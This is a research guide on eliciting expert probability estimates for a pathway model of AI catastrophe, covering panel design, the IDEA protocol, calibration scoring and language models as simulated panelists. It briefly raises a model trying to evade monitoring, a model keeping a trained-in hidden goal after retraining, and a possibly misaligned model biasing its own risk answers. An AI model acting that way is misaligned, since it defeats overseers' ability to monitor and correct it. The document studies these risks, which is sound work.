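Within any of these groups, a résumé is a poor predictor of accuracy. In the study by Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 76 people made predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, and their professional backgrounds did not explain who did well. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, concludes that the best predictor is past performance on closely related tasks, but that analysts rarely have data on this at the start. It therefore advises recruiting anyone who can understand the questions and making the group as varied as possible.

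### Who says yes, and what they stand to gain

People who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for people who run clinical trials, warns that eager volunteers may have stronger opinions for or against the treatment. The problem could be severe for AI, since many people work on AI safety because they think catastrophe is likely. Suppose that half of all qualified researchers put P(M|C) at 0.1 and the other half put it at 0.5, for an average of 0.30. If the more worried half are three times as likely to accept, the panel's average will be about 0.40. A panel of product engineers might lean just as far the other way.

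Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing at random from a list of eligible experts where possible, and recording why people decline. Attrition can be heavy. The reef researchers invited 305 people, of whom 101 consented, 76 answered the first round and 58 finished. Asking experts to nominate other experts introduces its own bias. In the reef study, the nominations for "expert" went to 85 men and 37 women.

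Jiang and colleagues also prefer experts who have no part in the trial. A panel on AI risk can't follow that advice strictly. Many of the people who know most about how leading companies train and correct their models are employees of those companies and may own shares in them. A high published value for P(F|C,M) could bring regulation that costs their employer money. Researchers at safety organizations have an interest too, since their funding depends on donors who take the risk seriously. Excluding both groups would leave few people who know the subject.

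A better course is to collect declarations of interest, limit the number of panelists from any one employer, and publish the answers by type of employer. If company employees give lower figures for F than outsiders do, readers will see the difference, though they won't know whether it comes from conflicts of interest or better information.

### How many people

Hemming and Burgman's guide recommends 10 to 20 participants, although the evidence it cites shows only minor gains beyond 6 to 12. A simple model shows why the gains shrink. Suppose each expert's answer contains a personal error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and all the experts also share an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error in the average of n answers then has a standard deviation of

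√(5² + 10²/n)

That gives an error of 11.2 points for one expert, 6.5 for six, 5.8 for twelve and 5.1 for a hundred. Adding people averages out their personal errors but doesn't reduce the error they share, so a varied panel helps more than a very large one.

These numbers apply to each question separately. If only five members of a 20-person panel know enough about emergency planning to judge H, the panel for H has five members. An analyst can recruit separate groups for different steps, but each group needs the same written account of the earlier steps.

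### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is named for its four steps, which are investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgments about biosecurity. Its designers tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community began in 2011.

According to Hemming and colleagues' guide, preparation takes two weeks to four months. At least two subject experts, preferably from outside the panel, review the draft questions. The organizers then hold an introductory meeting, often by telephone, to explain the procedure and go through the wording of the questions. From then until the discussion, panelists may consult any source and any person except one another.

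In the first round, each expert investigates the questions and answers them privately. If the answer is a quantity, the analyst asks four things in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

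The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage useless limits such as zero and infinity. Experts give the range first so that they consider both extremes before settling on a best estimate. Confidence below 50% would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range, which experts seldom intend.

Since experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges are not directly comparable. The analyst rescales them to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best estimate, C the expert's confidence and S the common level, the new limits are

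lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose the question is how many days will pass between the auditors' finding in M and the developer's first attempt to correct the system. An expert gives a lower limit of 8, an upper limit of 50 and a best estimate of 20, and is 60% confident that the range contains the true value. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best estimate by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 20 − (12 × 1.33) = 4 days and the upper limit becomes 20 + (30 × 1.33) = 60 days. If a converted lower limit is below zero, the analyst sets it to zero.

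The linear rule is crude. For a bell-shaped distribution, an 80% range is about 1.52 times as wide as a 60% range, so the rule makes the new range too narrow. Hemming and colleagues defend the rule as a way to put everyone's answers on one graph, and they tell experts to change any rescaled limits that don't reflect their beliefs.

Each step of the C-M-F-H chain is the probability of a single event, and for these IDEA drops the fourth question, which asks how confident the expert is in their range. An expert might give 0.10 as the lowest value of P(F|C,M), 0.60 as the highest and 0.30 as the best estimate. Asking how confident they are that the probability lies in that range would mean asking for a probability about a probability, which people find confusing. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes using this shorter form to ask how likely published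 social science findings were to replicate. Because the range has no stated confidence, the analyst cannot rescale it or check whether such ranges are too narrow. It is best read as a rough indication of how far the expert's answer might move.

After the first round, the analyst checks for mistakes, such as a proportion entered where a percentage was requested, and sends the experts a graph of all the answers under code names. A facilitator then leads a discussion, in person or by email, pointing out answers that differ widely and asking what could make the true value high or low. The experts compare evidence and find out whether they read the question the same way, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then answers again in private, and the analyst combines the second-round answers mathematically. Finally, the experts review the result, and the organizers publish it with the individual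 answers.

Practitioners disagree about when to hand out background evidence. Hemming and colleagues hold most of it back until the discussion, because experts may anchor on any figure they see. Jiang and colleagues send a dossier before the session to save time. For AI pathways, experts need the definitions and conditions first under either approach. They should probably not see other people's estimates of the same probability until after round one.

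### What to do with disagreement

Suppose three experts put P(F|C,M) at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. IDEA lets them debate and revise their estimates. If none of them changes their estimate, the analyst reports the average, 0.30, along with the three individual estimates.

Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a study of language models as panelists. Disagreement tends to shrink from round to round, but the final figures don't show why. The third expert might come down to 0.40 because the others had a good argument or only because they outnumbered her.

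The Sheffield method, SHELF, starts with private judgments and ends with a single group judgment. The European Food Safety Authority's *Dietary reference values for sodium* explains that the group judgment should be the reasonable view of an impartial expert who has heard all the judgments and reasons. This approach can break a deadlock, because an expert who said 0.60 can accept that an outsider would settle on 0.25 without giving up her own opinion. But her 0.60 is then recorded only in the notes. The nuclear industry's SSHAC process also relies on structured debate between experts. *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a review of consultation methods, lists dominant voices, groupthink and deference to seniority as known problems of face-to-face panels.

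In interviews of the kind Roger Cooke designed, a facilitator normally questions each expert alone, and the experts don't have to reconcile their answers. The experts or the decision-makers agree beforehand on a rule for combining the answers, usually performance weighting. If the expert who said 0.60 has by far the best score on the seed questions, the combined answer could be close to 0.60.

IDEA seems the best starting point for AI catastrophe. Experts probably differ about F because they have different ideas of how AI systems work, and a single agreed figure would hide that. They also live in many countries, and IDEA works by email or video call. The analyst can still use Cooke's scoring by adding seed questions to the first round.

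### Does discussion help?

The reef study is a fairly direct test. Its participants were randomly assigned to eight groups and answered 14 questions on topics such as water temperature, coral bleaching and starfish numbers. Monitoring programs later supplied the answers to 13 of them. The groups' averages were almost always better than individuals' answers, and discussion improved both.

One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute tow at a particular reef. In one group, all but one person answered 0.50 or less, but the remaining answer raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. A participant in the study who had entered 60 said during the discussion that this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. Two other questions turned out to be ambiguous,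 even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them for clarity.

Much of the benefit of discussion in cases like these comes from catching mistakes and misreadings. Discussion may therefore help with conditional questions, which people misread easily, but this doesn't show that it helps experts who understand the question and disagree about the world.

Narrower disagreement after discussion is weaker evidence that the discussion helped. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* used IDEA in a survey of African wildlife, and the standard error of the experts' scores fell after discussion for 85% of the animal scores and 88% of the plant scores. The experts may have come to understand the questions in the same way, or they may have talked each other into the same error.

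### Does the four-part question help?

People who give ranges are usually overconfident. Haran notes in a dissertation on the subject that ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time typically do so about half the time.

The main evidence for the four-part question comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), which compared it with a three-point format in which experts give a lowest, highest and best value for a confidence level set by the analyst. In three small studies, 79 epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists estimated disease rates or marine animal populations. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues regard as much better than in earlier work. The four-part question outperformed the three-point format by 0.61 standard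 deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested whether asking for a range before a best estimate affects accuracy. In three experiments, 550 members of the public estimated percentages, some giving the range first and others the best estimate first. Eight of nine comparisons showed no significant difference in accuracy. With all the data combined, asking for the range first helped slightly, reducing an average error of about 22 percentage points by 1.5 to 2 points. The order made no difference to the quality of the ranges, which contained the true value only 62% to 67% of the time after being rescaled to 80% confidence.

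The linear rescaling rule can't explain much of that shortfall, because the participants' average confidence was already about 74% and the rule barely widened their ranges. So the four-part question is worth using for quantities, but an analyst should expect an "80%" range to miss the true value about a third of the time.

### Training, fatigue and anonymity

Practice questions needn't concern AI, but they should have answers that arrive soon, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon. For a pathway study, some should be conditional, such as "If it rains tomorrow, what is the probability that your train is late?", so that the facilitator can correct misreadings before they affect the real answers. Even simple instructions can help. In Mandel and colleagues' first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or contradictory (for instance, the best estimate was outside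 the range). In the third, the researchers moved the task to the start of the session and reminded people that the lowest value should be below the best estimate, and the share fell to 11%.

Hemming and colleagues' guide sets a limit of 15 to 20 questions for a day of face-to-face work. A pathway model can easily need more. An event with three yes-or-no parents has eight conditional probabilities, which become 24 numbers in the three-part form, and the experts have to give all of them again in the second round. In SaferAI's study of ransomware, nine experts answered for five levels of AI capability over two rounds, and Lorenz and Fritz found that the experts left 13% of the spaces for written reasons blank. An analyst can spread the questions over several weeks, divide them among groups, or at least vary their order so that the same step doesn't always come last.

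Code names keep panelists from deferring to a famous colleague. They also protect employees whose estimates might embarrass their company. But AI safety is a small field, and people may recognize each other's arguments, so the facilitator should paraphrase written comments before circulating them. If participants consent, the organizers can publish their names and interests without linking any name to an estimate.

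### Very small probabilities

A percentage scale works for M and F in the running example, but it works badly for a whole pathway or for a step that an expert considers nearly impossible. On a slider marked in whole percentages, the smallest answer above zero is 1%. An expert who believes the probability is one in 10,000 must either overstate it a hundredfold or enter zero, and a zero anywhere in the chain makes the product zero.

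The simplest remedy is to let people write "1 in ___". A logarithmic scale puts equal space between 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. Odds help in a similar way near both 0% and 100%, since a probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and 99.9% is 999 to 1. Some people find it easier to compare the event with a run of coin flips. The chance of five heads in a row is 1 in 32, ten is about 1 in 1,000, and twenty is about one in a million. The interviewer can ask whether the event is more or less likely than each of these to narrow down the answer.

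These scales can also influence answers. If five of the six marks on a scale lie at 1 in 100 or below, experts may conclude that the analyst expects a small number. This is similar to how they spread probability over whatever outcomes a list contains. The analyst can check for this effect by giving half the panel a different scale and comparing the results.

An answer of zero needs a follow-up question. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of the reef data, used a scoring method that could not handle some zeros. It describes replacing a zero with 0.00001 if it was the lowest value and 0.0001 if it was the best estimate. That may do little harm when experts are estimating a number of sightings. When they are estimating the probability of mass harm, the substitute could determine the final result, so the expert should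 supply it.

### Language models as panelists

Lorenz and Fritz ran a Delphi panel using only language models. For questions about hacking, they had one model play five experts: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert gave an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the model summarized the answers without identifying who gave them, and the five then revised their estimates. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since surpassed.

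Since nobody knows the true values of these risks, Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. On three published benchmarks of hacking ability, they hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' rates. The correlation between estimates and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

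These results are impressive but show less than they seem to. The panels answered in a single round, so the test can't show whether the Delphi procedure helped. On one benchmark, much of the correlation came from knowing that agents do far better on some kinds of task than on others. Within each kind of task, the correlation was 0.71. The true value fell within the panelists' plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

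Lorenz and Fritz also removed the names of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation then fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks, so when the names were included, the models must have been using information about the agents as well as the other numbers in the list.

The second set of tests compared simulated panels with human ones. The human estimates came from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), in which two human panels estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with an AI system's help. The human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1 by 12.8.

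Agreement was worse when the questions were open-ended. The human panel and the models estimated how many groups would carry out ransomware attacks with the help of a very capable AI system, against a baseline of 10. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. In a repeat of a 2019 study of melting ice sheets, both models' medians for sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human figure of 120.

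One disagreement between the human and simulated panels came from the wording of a condition. The experts' worksheet said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question was meant to be about the ransom when a victim pays, but it could also be read as being about the average over all successful attacks. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while the human panel used $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

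The second round made this error worse. One Opus 4.1 panelist had read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After reading a summary that described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, it cut its answer to $275,000 on the grounds that its original answer was an outlier. Human Delphi panels face the same hazard.

SaferAI had already tried simulated experts in its own risk models. Murray and colleagues describe four validation tests that Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran. The first checked whether the simulated experts could tell from descriptions of hacking tasks how long people had taken to solve them. The second checked whether their estimates of how much an AI system would help attackers rose with the difficulty of the tasks it could do. The third checked whether the estimates moved in the right direction when attackers or defenders became stronger. The fourth compared the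 trends in the estimates with those of human groups.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated experts resembled the more cautious humans in those early experiments and again in a full model of ransomware attacks, so the ransomware model may underestimate total risk. Their estimates also varied less than the humans' did. The human estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, but for some steps the simulated experts estimated that an AI system able to do a harder task would help attackers less than one limited to an easier task, which makes little sense. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, Opus 4.1's estimates were too high, so the direction of the bias depends on the language model and an analyst can't apply the same correction to all of them.

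*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), a later test, found that larger models gave better estimates but that extra reasoning did not always help. It recommends always adjusting a model's ranges using at least 15 questions with known answers, until the ranges contain the true answer as often as their stated confidence implies. The adjustment is reliable only to the extent that those questions resemble the target questions.

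### Why simulated experts can't replace the panel

One model playing five roles cannot replace five experts. On SaferAI's ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles on the same model and 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the second round, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. In the earlier formula, adding roles removes little error because the roles share nearly all of it. Several models from different developers would be better, but they too are trained on much of the same text.

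That text includes the experts' own papers, so a model that agrees with a human panel may be repeating what the experts wrote. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The models may also have seen the answers in training. One of the hacking benchmarks appeared before their training data ended, so Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall its results without any context. The errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test, which suggests that the models had not simply memorized the scores. The ice-sheet study is also older than the models, and Lorenz and Fritz can't rule out a leak there.

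Asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems will be is also somewhat circular. If M is true of the system on the panel, its answers about M are worthless. Even if M is false, developers train their models in how to talk about AI risk, so a panel built on one company's model may reflect that company's opinion. Benchmarks of hacking ability don't test for either problem.

The most serious problem is the lack of ground truth. Estimating a hidden success rate from a table of similar agents is interpolation. Lorenz and Fritz found that panels disagreed most at long horizons and on open-ended counts, where there is little to interpolate from. There is also little to interpolate from when estimating P(F|C,M) in 2035. Human experts have no ground truth for it either, but they can bring evidence that isn't in a model's training data.

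Simulated panels are more useful for testing a questionnaire before the human experts see it. Repeating the malware study with GPT-5.1 cost $1.69 and took five minutes, so an analyst can try several wordings of every condition and find ambiguities like the one about ransoms.

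## Writing and scoring seed questions

Seed questions let an analyst test a panel years before the C-M-F-H chain resolves. The best-known way to use them is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which scores experts on calibration and informativeness and converts the scores into weights. An analyst who plans to weight everyone equally can still use the scores to check whether the panel is overconfident.

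### What makes a good seed

The experts must not know the answer to a seed question when they respond, and the analyst must be able to look up an undisputed answer later. A seed should also require the same kind of thinking as the target questions. "How many parameters did GPT-3 have?" only tests memory. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise writing seeds that require experts to combine several sources of uncertainty, as the targets do, and using the same format for both. The air pollution experiment suggested that skill at one format may not carry over to another.

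When the target is something new, the seeds have to be about closely related cases. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite that had recently reached a new species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the seeds concerned the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. A study of what Asian carp would do to Lake Erie also had to use related cases. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* lists all 15 of its seeds, most of which are about fish already in the lake (for example, the total weight of walleye and the share of fish in the diet of yellow perch). Only one is about carp, specifically how many kilograms people caught in two stretches of an Illinois waterway in 2012.

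A seed should also be hard enough to separate good judges from bad ones. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did no better on the first 38 questions to resolve than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. An analyst can try both rules on a draft seed and drop the seed if either obviously gives the answer.

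Hanea and Nane recommend getting a couple of people from the field to help write the seed questions. Those people can't then join the panel. If the panel combines several fields, each field needs its own seed questions, because an emergency planner's score on machine learning questions is weak evidence of how well that person judges H.

### Forecasts or past facts

Hanea and Nane prefer short-term forecasts to questions about the past, because nobody can look up the answer to a forecast. In their example, a panel meets in November to answer questions about vaccination rates in a World Health Organization report due in December. The next best choice is a past fact from the experts' own field that is not yet public, such as a figure in a confidential report on salmonella outbreaks.

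Published facts are harder to use as seed questions with the IDEA protocol because it lets panelists consult any source before the discussion. Someone has to watch the experts answer, in person or by video, and the background dossier must not contain the answers.

Forecasting questions delay scoring, and some never resolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and most panels will want questions that resolve closer to six months.

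News can also arrive while the survey is open. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task, in hours of human expert time, the best AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this measure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, with three days of the survey left, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Anyone who answered after that had a much easier question. The analyst should keep the survey short and record when each answer came in.

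Registered trials are a good source of forecasting questions, because the registration describes in advance exactly what the researchers will measure. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used registrations and analysis plans to write questions for language models. The models answered without internet access, and a separate check looked for results the models could recall from training. The check found none among the 39 papers in the study, though the models did recall some results from papers excluded because their findings were already public. Simulated panelists need the same check for recalled results.

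Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when the panel has a full day and no more than 35 targets, though they acknowledge that this is based on experience rather than studies of fatigue. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined 49 studies with between seven and 21 seeds each, and 21 of the studies had exactly ten. The IDEA guide allows only 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so 15 seeds will probably need their own session.

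### The calibration score

For each seed, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An IDEA range rescaled to 90% can stand in for the outer two if the expert's best estimate is a median. These percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, and a calibrated expert's true values should fall in them with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Once the answers are in, the analyst works out the share of true values that actually fell in each interval. Call those four shares s. If there are n seeds, the probability of getting exactly these counts is proportional to p₁ raised to the power ns₁, times p₂ raised to the power ns₂, and so on. The probabilities that would have made the observed counts most likely are the shares s themselves. The logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is n × I(s,p), where

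I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

I is the relative information of s with respect to p. It is zero if the two match and grows as they diverge. An empty interval contributes nothing to the sum. If the expert is calibrated and the seeds are independent, 2nI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares add to one, so only three can vary freely. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would get a 2nI at least this large.

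Suppose that two experts, Ruth and Sam, each answer ten seeds. One of Ruth's true values falls below her 5th percentile, four fall between the 5th and the median, four between the median and the 95th, and one above the 95th. For Ruth,

I = (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05)) + (2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044

so 2nI is about 0.89 and her score is 0.83. Sam's counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4. For him,

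I = (2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05)) + (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45)) = 1.664 − 0.301 = 1.363

so 2nI is about 27.3. The table adds two experts whose results lie between theirs.

| Counts in the four intervals | Values outside the 90% range | 2nI | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (Ruth) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 (Sam) | 8 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

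Ruth's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten seeds. A perfect 1 would require half a true value to fall in each outer interval, which is impossible, so it takes at least 20 seeds.

### The informativeness score

An expert could be calibrated and still tell us little by giving very wide ranges. The informativeness score measures how far an expert's distribution is from a flat one. It uses the same relative information formula, but compares the probability in each interval with the share of the scale that the interval covers.

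For a percentage, the scale runs from 0 to 100. If Ruth gives 30, 50 and 70 as her percentiles, her intervals cover 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 of the scale, and her informativeness is

(2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30)) + (2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.20)) = 0.55

For Sam's answers of 45, 50 and 55, the same calculation gives 1.76. The analyst averages these figures over all the seeds. If Ruth and Sam give ranges like these throughout, the Classical Model, which sets weights by multiplying the two scores, still gives Ruth about 50,000 times Sam's weight. Cooke intended calibration to dominate so that experts could not make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

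When the quantity is not a percentage, the analyst has to choose the ends of the scale. The usual rule, according to Cooke (2022) in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, is to take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, then extend it at both ends, typically by 10%. One expert with an extremely high upper limit therefore makes everyone else look more informative, and scores from different studies aren't comparable. If the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane advise using a logarithmic scale.

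Informativeness also depends on how an expert spreads probability within a range, not only on the range's width. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, an expert who gives 15, 17 and 75 scores about the same as one who gives 40, 50 and 60, because the first expert puts almost half of the probability between 15 and 17.

### How little ten seeds can show

Sam is clearly overconfident, but most comparisons are less clear. With ten seeds, a calibrated expert would have an average of only 0.5 true values in each outer interval. A common rule for this kind of test is that the expected count in every interval should be at least five, or at the very least one. Cooke concedes that ten seeds can reveal only large differences, but defends the number as a compromise, given the limits on experts' time.

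With ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance that three or more true values fall outside their 90% ranges. An overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time, has a 38% chance that two or fewer fall outside. A ten-question test will therefore often rank the overconfident expert level with or ahead of the calibrated one.

Small accidents can also change an expert's score. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give the same ranges for ten seeds. One gives four medians that are exactly right but scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling below it. They recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring finer differences.

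Large differences between experts' scores seem to be common. Of 322 experts in Classical Model studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05. In the carp study, the 11 experts' scores ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76. One expert answered only 11 of the 15 seed questions, which would have been an advantage because a test with fewer seeds is more lenient. The analysts therefore scored everyone as if there had been 11 seeds, which raised the top score from 0.66 to 0.76.

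The bigger worry for AI is that the seeds may not be independent. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seeds. Nane and Cooke calculate that differences between the questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between the experts explained less than 2%. The experts tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. If a panel's ten seeds are all benchmark scores and AI progress turns out faster than expected, all ten could land above the experts' medians for that one reason, but the p-value would be calculated as if they were ten separate pieces of evidence.

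### Scoring yes-or-no questions

Each step of the C-M-F-H chain is a yes-or-no event, so seeds in the same format would be too. *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) describes a version of the calibration score for such events. The analyst sorts an expert's probabilities into ten bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), then compares each bin's midpoint with the share of its events that happened. The comparison again uses relative information, summed over the bins, and a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom.

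Scoring calibration in probability bins takes many questions. Under one rule of thumb, each bin should have at least four expected occurrences and four expected non-occurrences. The lowest bin, with a midpoint of 5%, then needs 80 questions, and all ten bins together need 288. When Hanea and Nane simulated perfectly calibrated experts with ten questions each, high scores came up much more often than low ones, although every score should have been equally likely. They also scored participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament with two variants of the method. A person's two scores sometimes differed by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for people who had answered more than 20 questions.

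The alternative is to score each answer separately and take the average. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Nane and Cooke use a version that doubles this, so scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). An expert who says 0.7 gets 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 if the event happens and 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 if it doesn't. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened, and higher is better. The same expert gets −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

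Both scores are "proper", which means that experts get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line. If an expert believes the probability is q but says r, the expected score is

2q(1 − r)² + 2(1 − q)r² = 2(r − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

and only the first term depends on r. It is smallest when r equals q.

The Brier and log scores treat rare events very differently. If an event happens after one expert gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 1.96 and 2.00, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The log score therefore seems better suited to catastrophe, but an expert who gives 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays there whatever they answer later.

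Nane and Cooke argue that neither score is fit for judging experts. In their example, two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. For Forecaster 1, it rains on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days, and so on. For Forecaster 2, it rains on one day in each of the five groups below 50% and on 99 days in each of the five groups above.

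| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy days when the forecast was 35% | 35 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Rainy days when the forecast was 65% | 65 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Average log score (higher is better) | −0.50 | −0.32 |

Forecaster 1 is perfectly calibrated and Forecaster 2 is badly miscalibrated, but Forecaster 2 scores better on both measures because Forecaster 2 is far better at telling wet days from dry ones. The scores are reasonable, since someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be wrong on 1% of days with Forecaster 2 and on 25% with Forecaster 1.

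But a pathway model multiplies probabilities, so they need to be calibrated. Forecaster 2 gives 35% to events that happen 1% of the time. Multiplying their estimates for three such independent steps would give 4.3%, when the true probability is one in a million. An analyst with 1,000 past forecasts could detect and correct this error, but nobody will have that many from an AI expert.

Asking whether a benchmark score will pass 50%, then 60%, then 70% adds little information, because the answers are closely correlated. A sensible compromise is to use 10 to 15 quantities for the calibration score and as many separate yes-or-no seeds as the panel will tolerate, scored with a Brier or log score. The analyst should report the two results separately, since Hanea and Nane warn against mixing the two kinds of question in the Classical Model.

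### Sample seeds for an AI panel

The following seed questions would suit a panel that meets in January 2027. In a real questionnaire, the analyst would fill in the names and say who decides each answer.

| Seed | Nearest step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What is the longest task, in hours of expert time, that METR will report an AI model completing 80% of the time by 30 June 2027? | C | The trend may answer it |
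| What will be the highest published score by 30 June 2027 on a named hacking benchmark where the best model now scores between 20% and 60%? | C | Developers choose what to publish |
| What will the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic be on 30 June 2027, according to a named source? | C | The companies' accounts are private |
| In what percentage of runs of a named test will a developer's next flagship model try to evade monitoring, according to its safety report? | M | The model may recognize the test |
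| Researchers have trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and will retrain it by a stated method. In what percentage of test runs will it still pursue that goal? | F | Small model, no real users |
| Will a named developer withdraw a released model for safety reasons by 30 June 2027? | F | "No" is usually right |
| How many incidents from January to March 2027 will a named database of AI incidents list on 30 June 2027? | H, loosely | The count depends on the editors' effort |
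| In a named trial now under way, what percentage of novices with access to AI will complete a set of laboratory tasks? | None (misuse) | Small numbers of people |

Questions like these can become void or rely on outdated figures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI, that had both problems. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion abilities from "medium" to "high", but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, which voided the question. Another question gave $4.7 billion as the starting figure for AI companies' annualized revenue, but part of that figure was already months old.

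The same survey suggests that benchmark seeds alone are not enough, because a pathway model mostly needs judgments about effects in the world, and forecasts of those were less accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was 20 points too low. For revenue, the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecast for the share of Americans who would call technology the country's most important problem was about three times too high.

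### A laboratory trial as a seed

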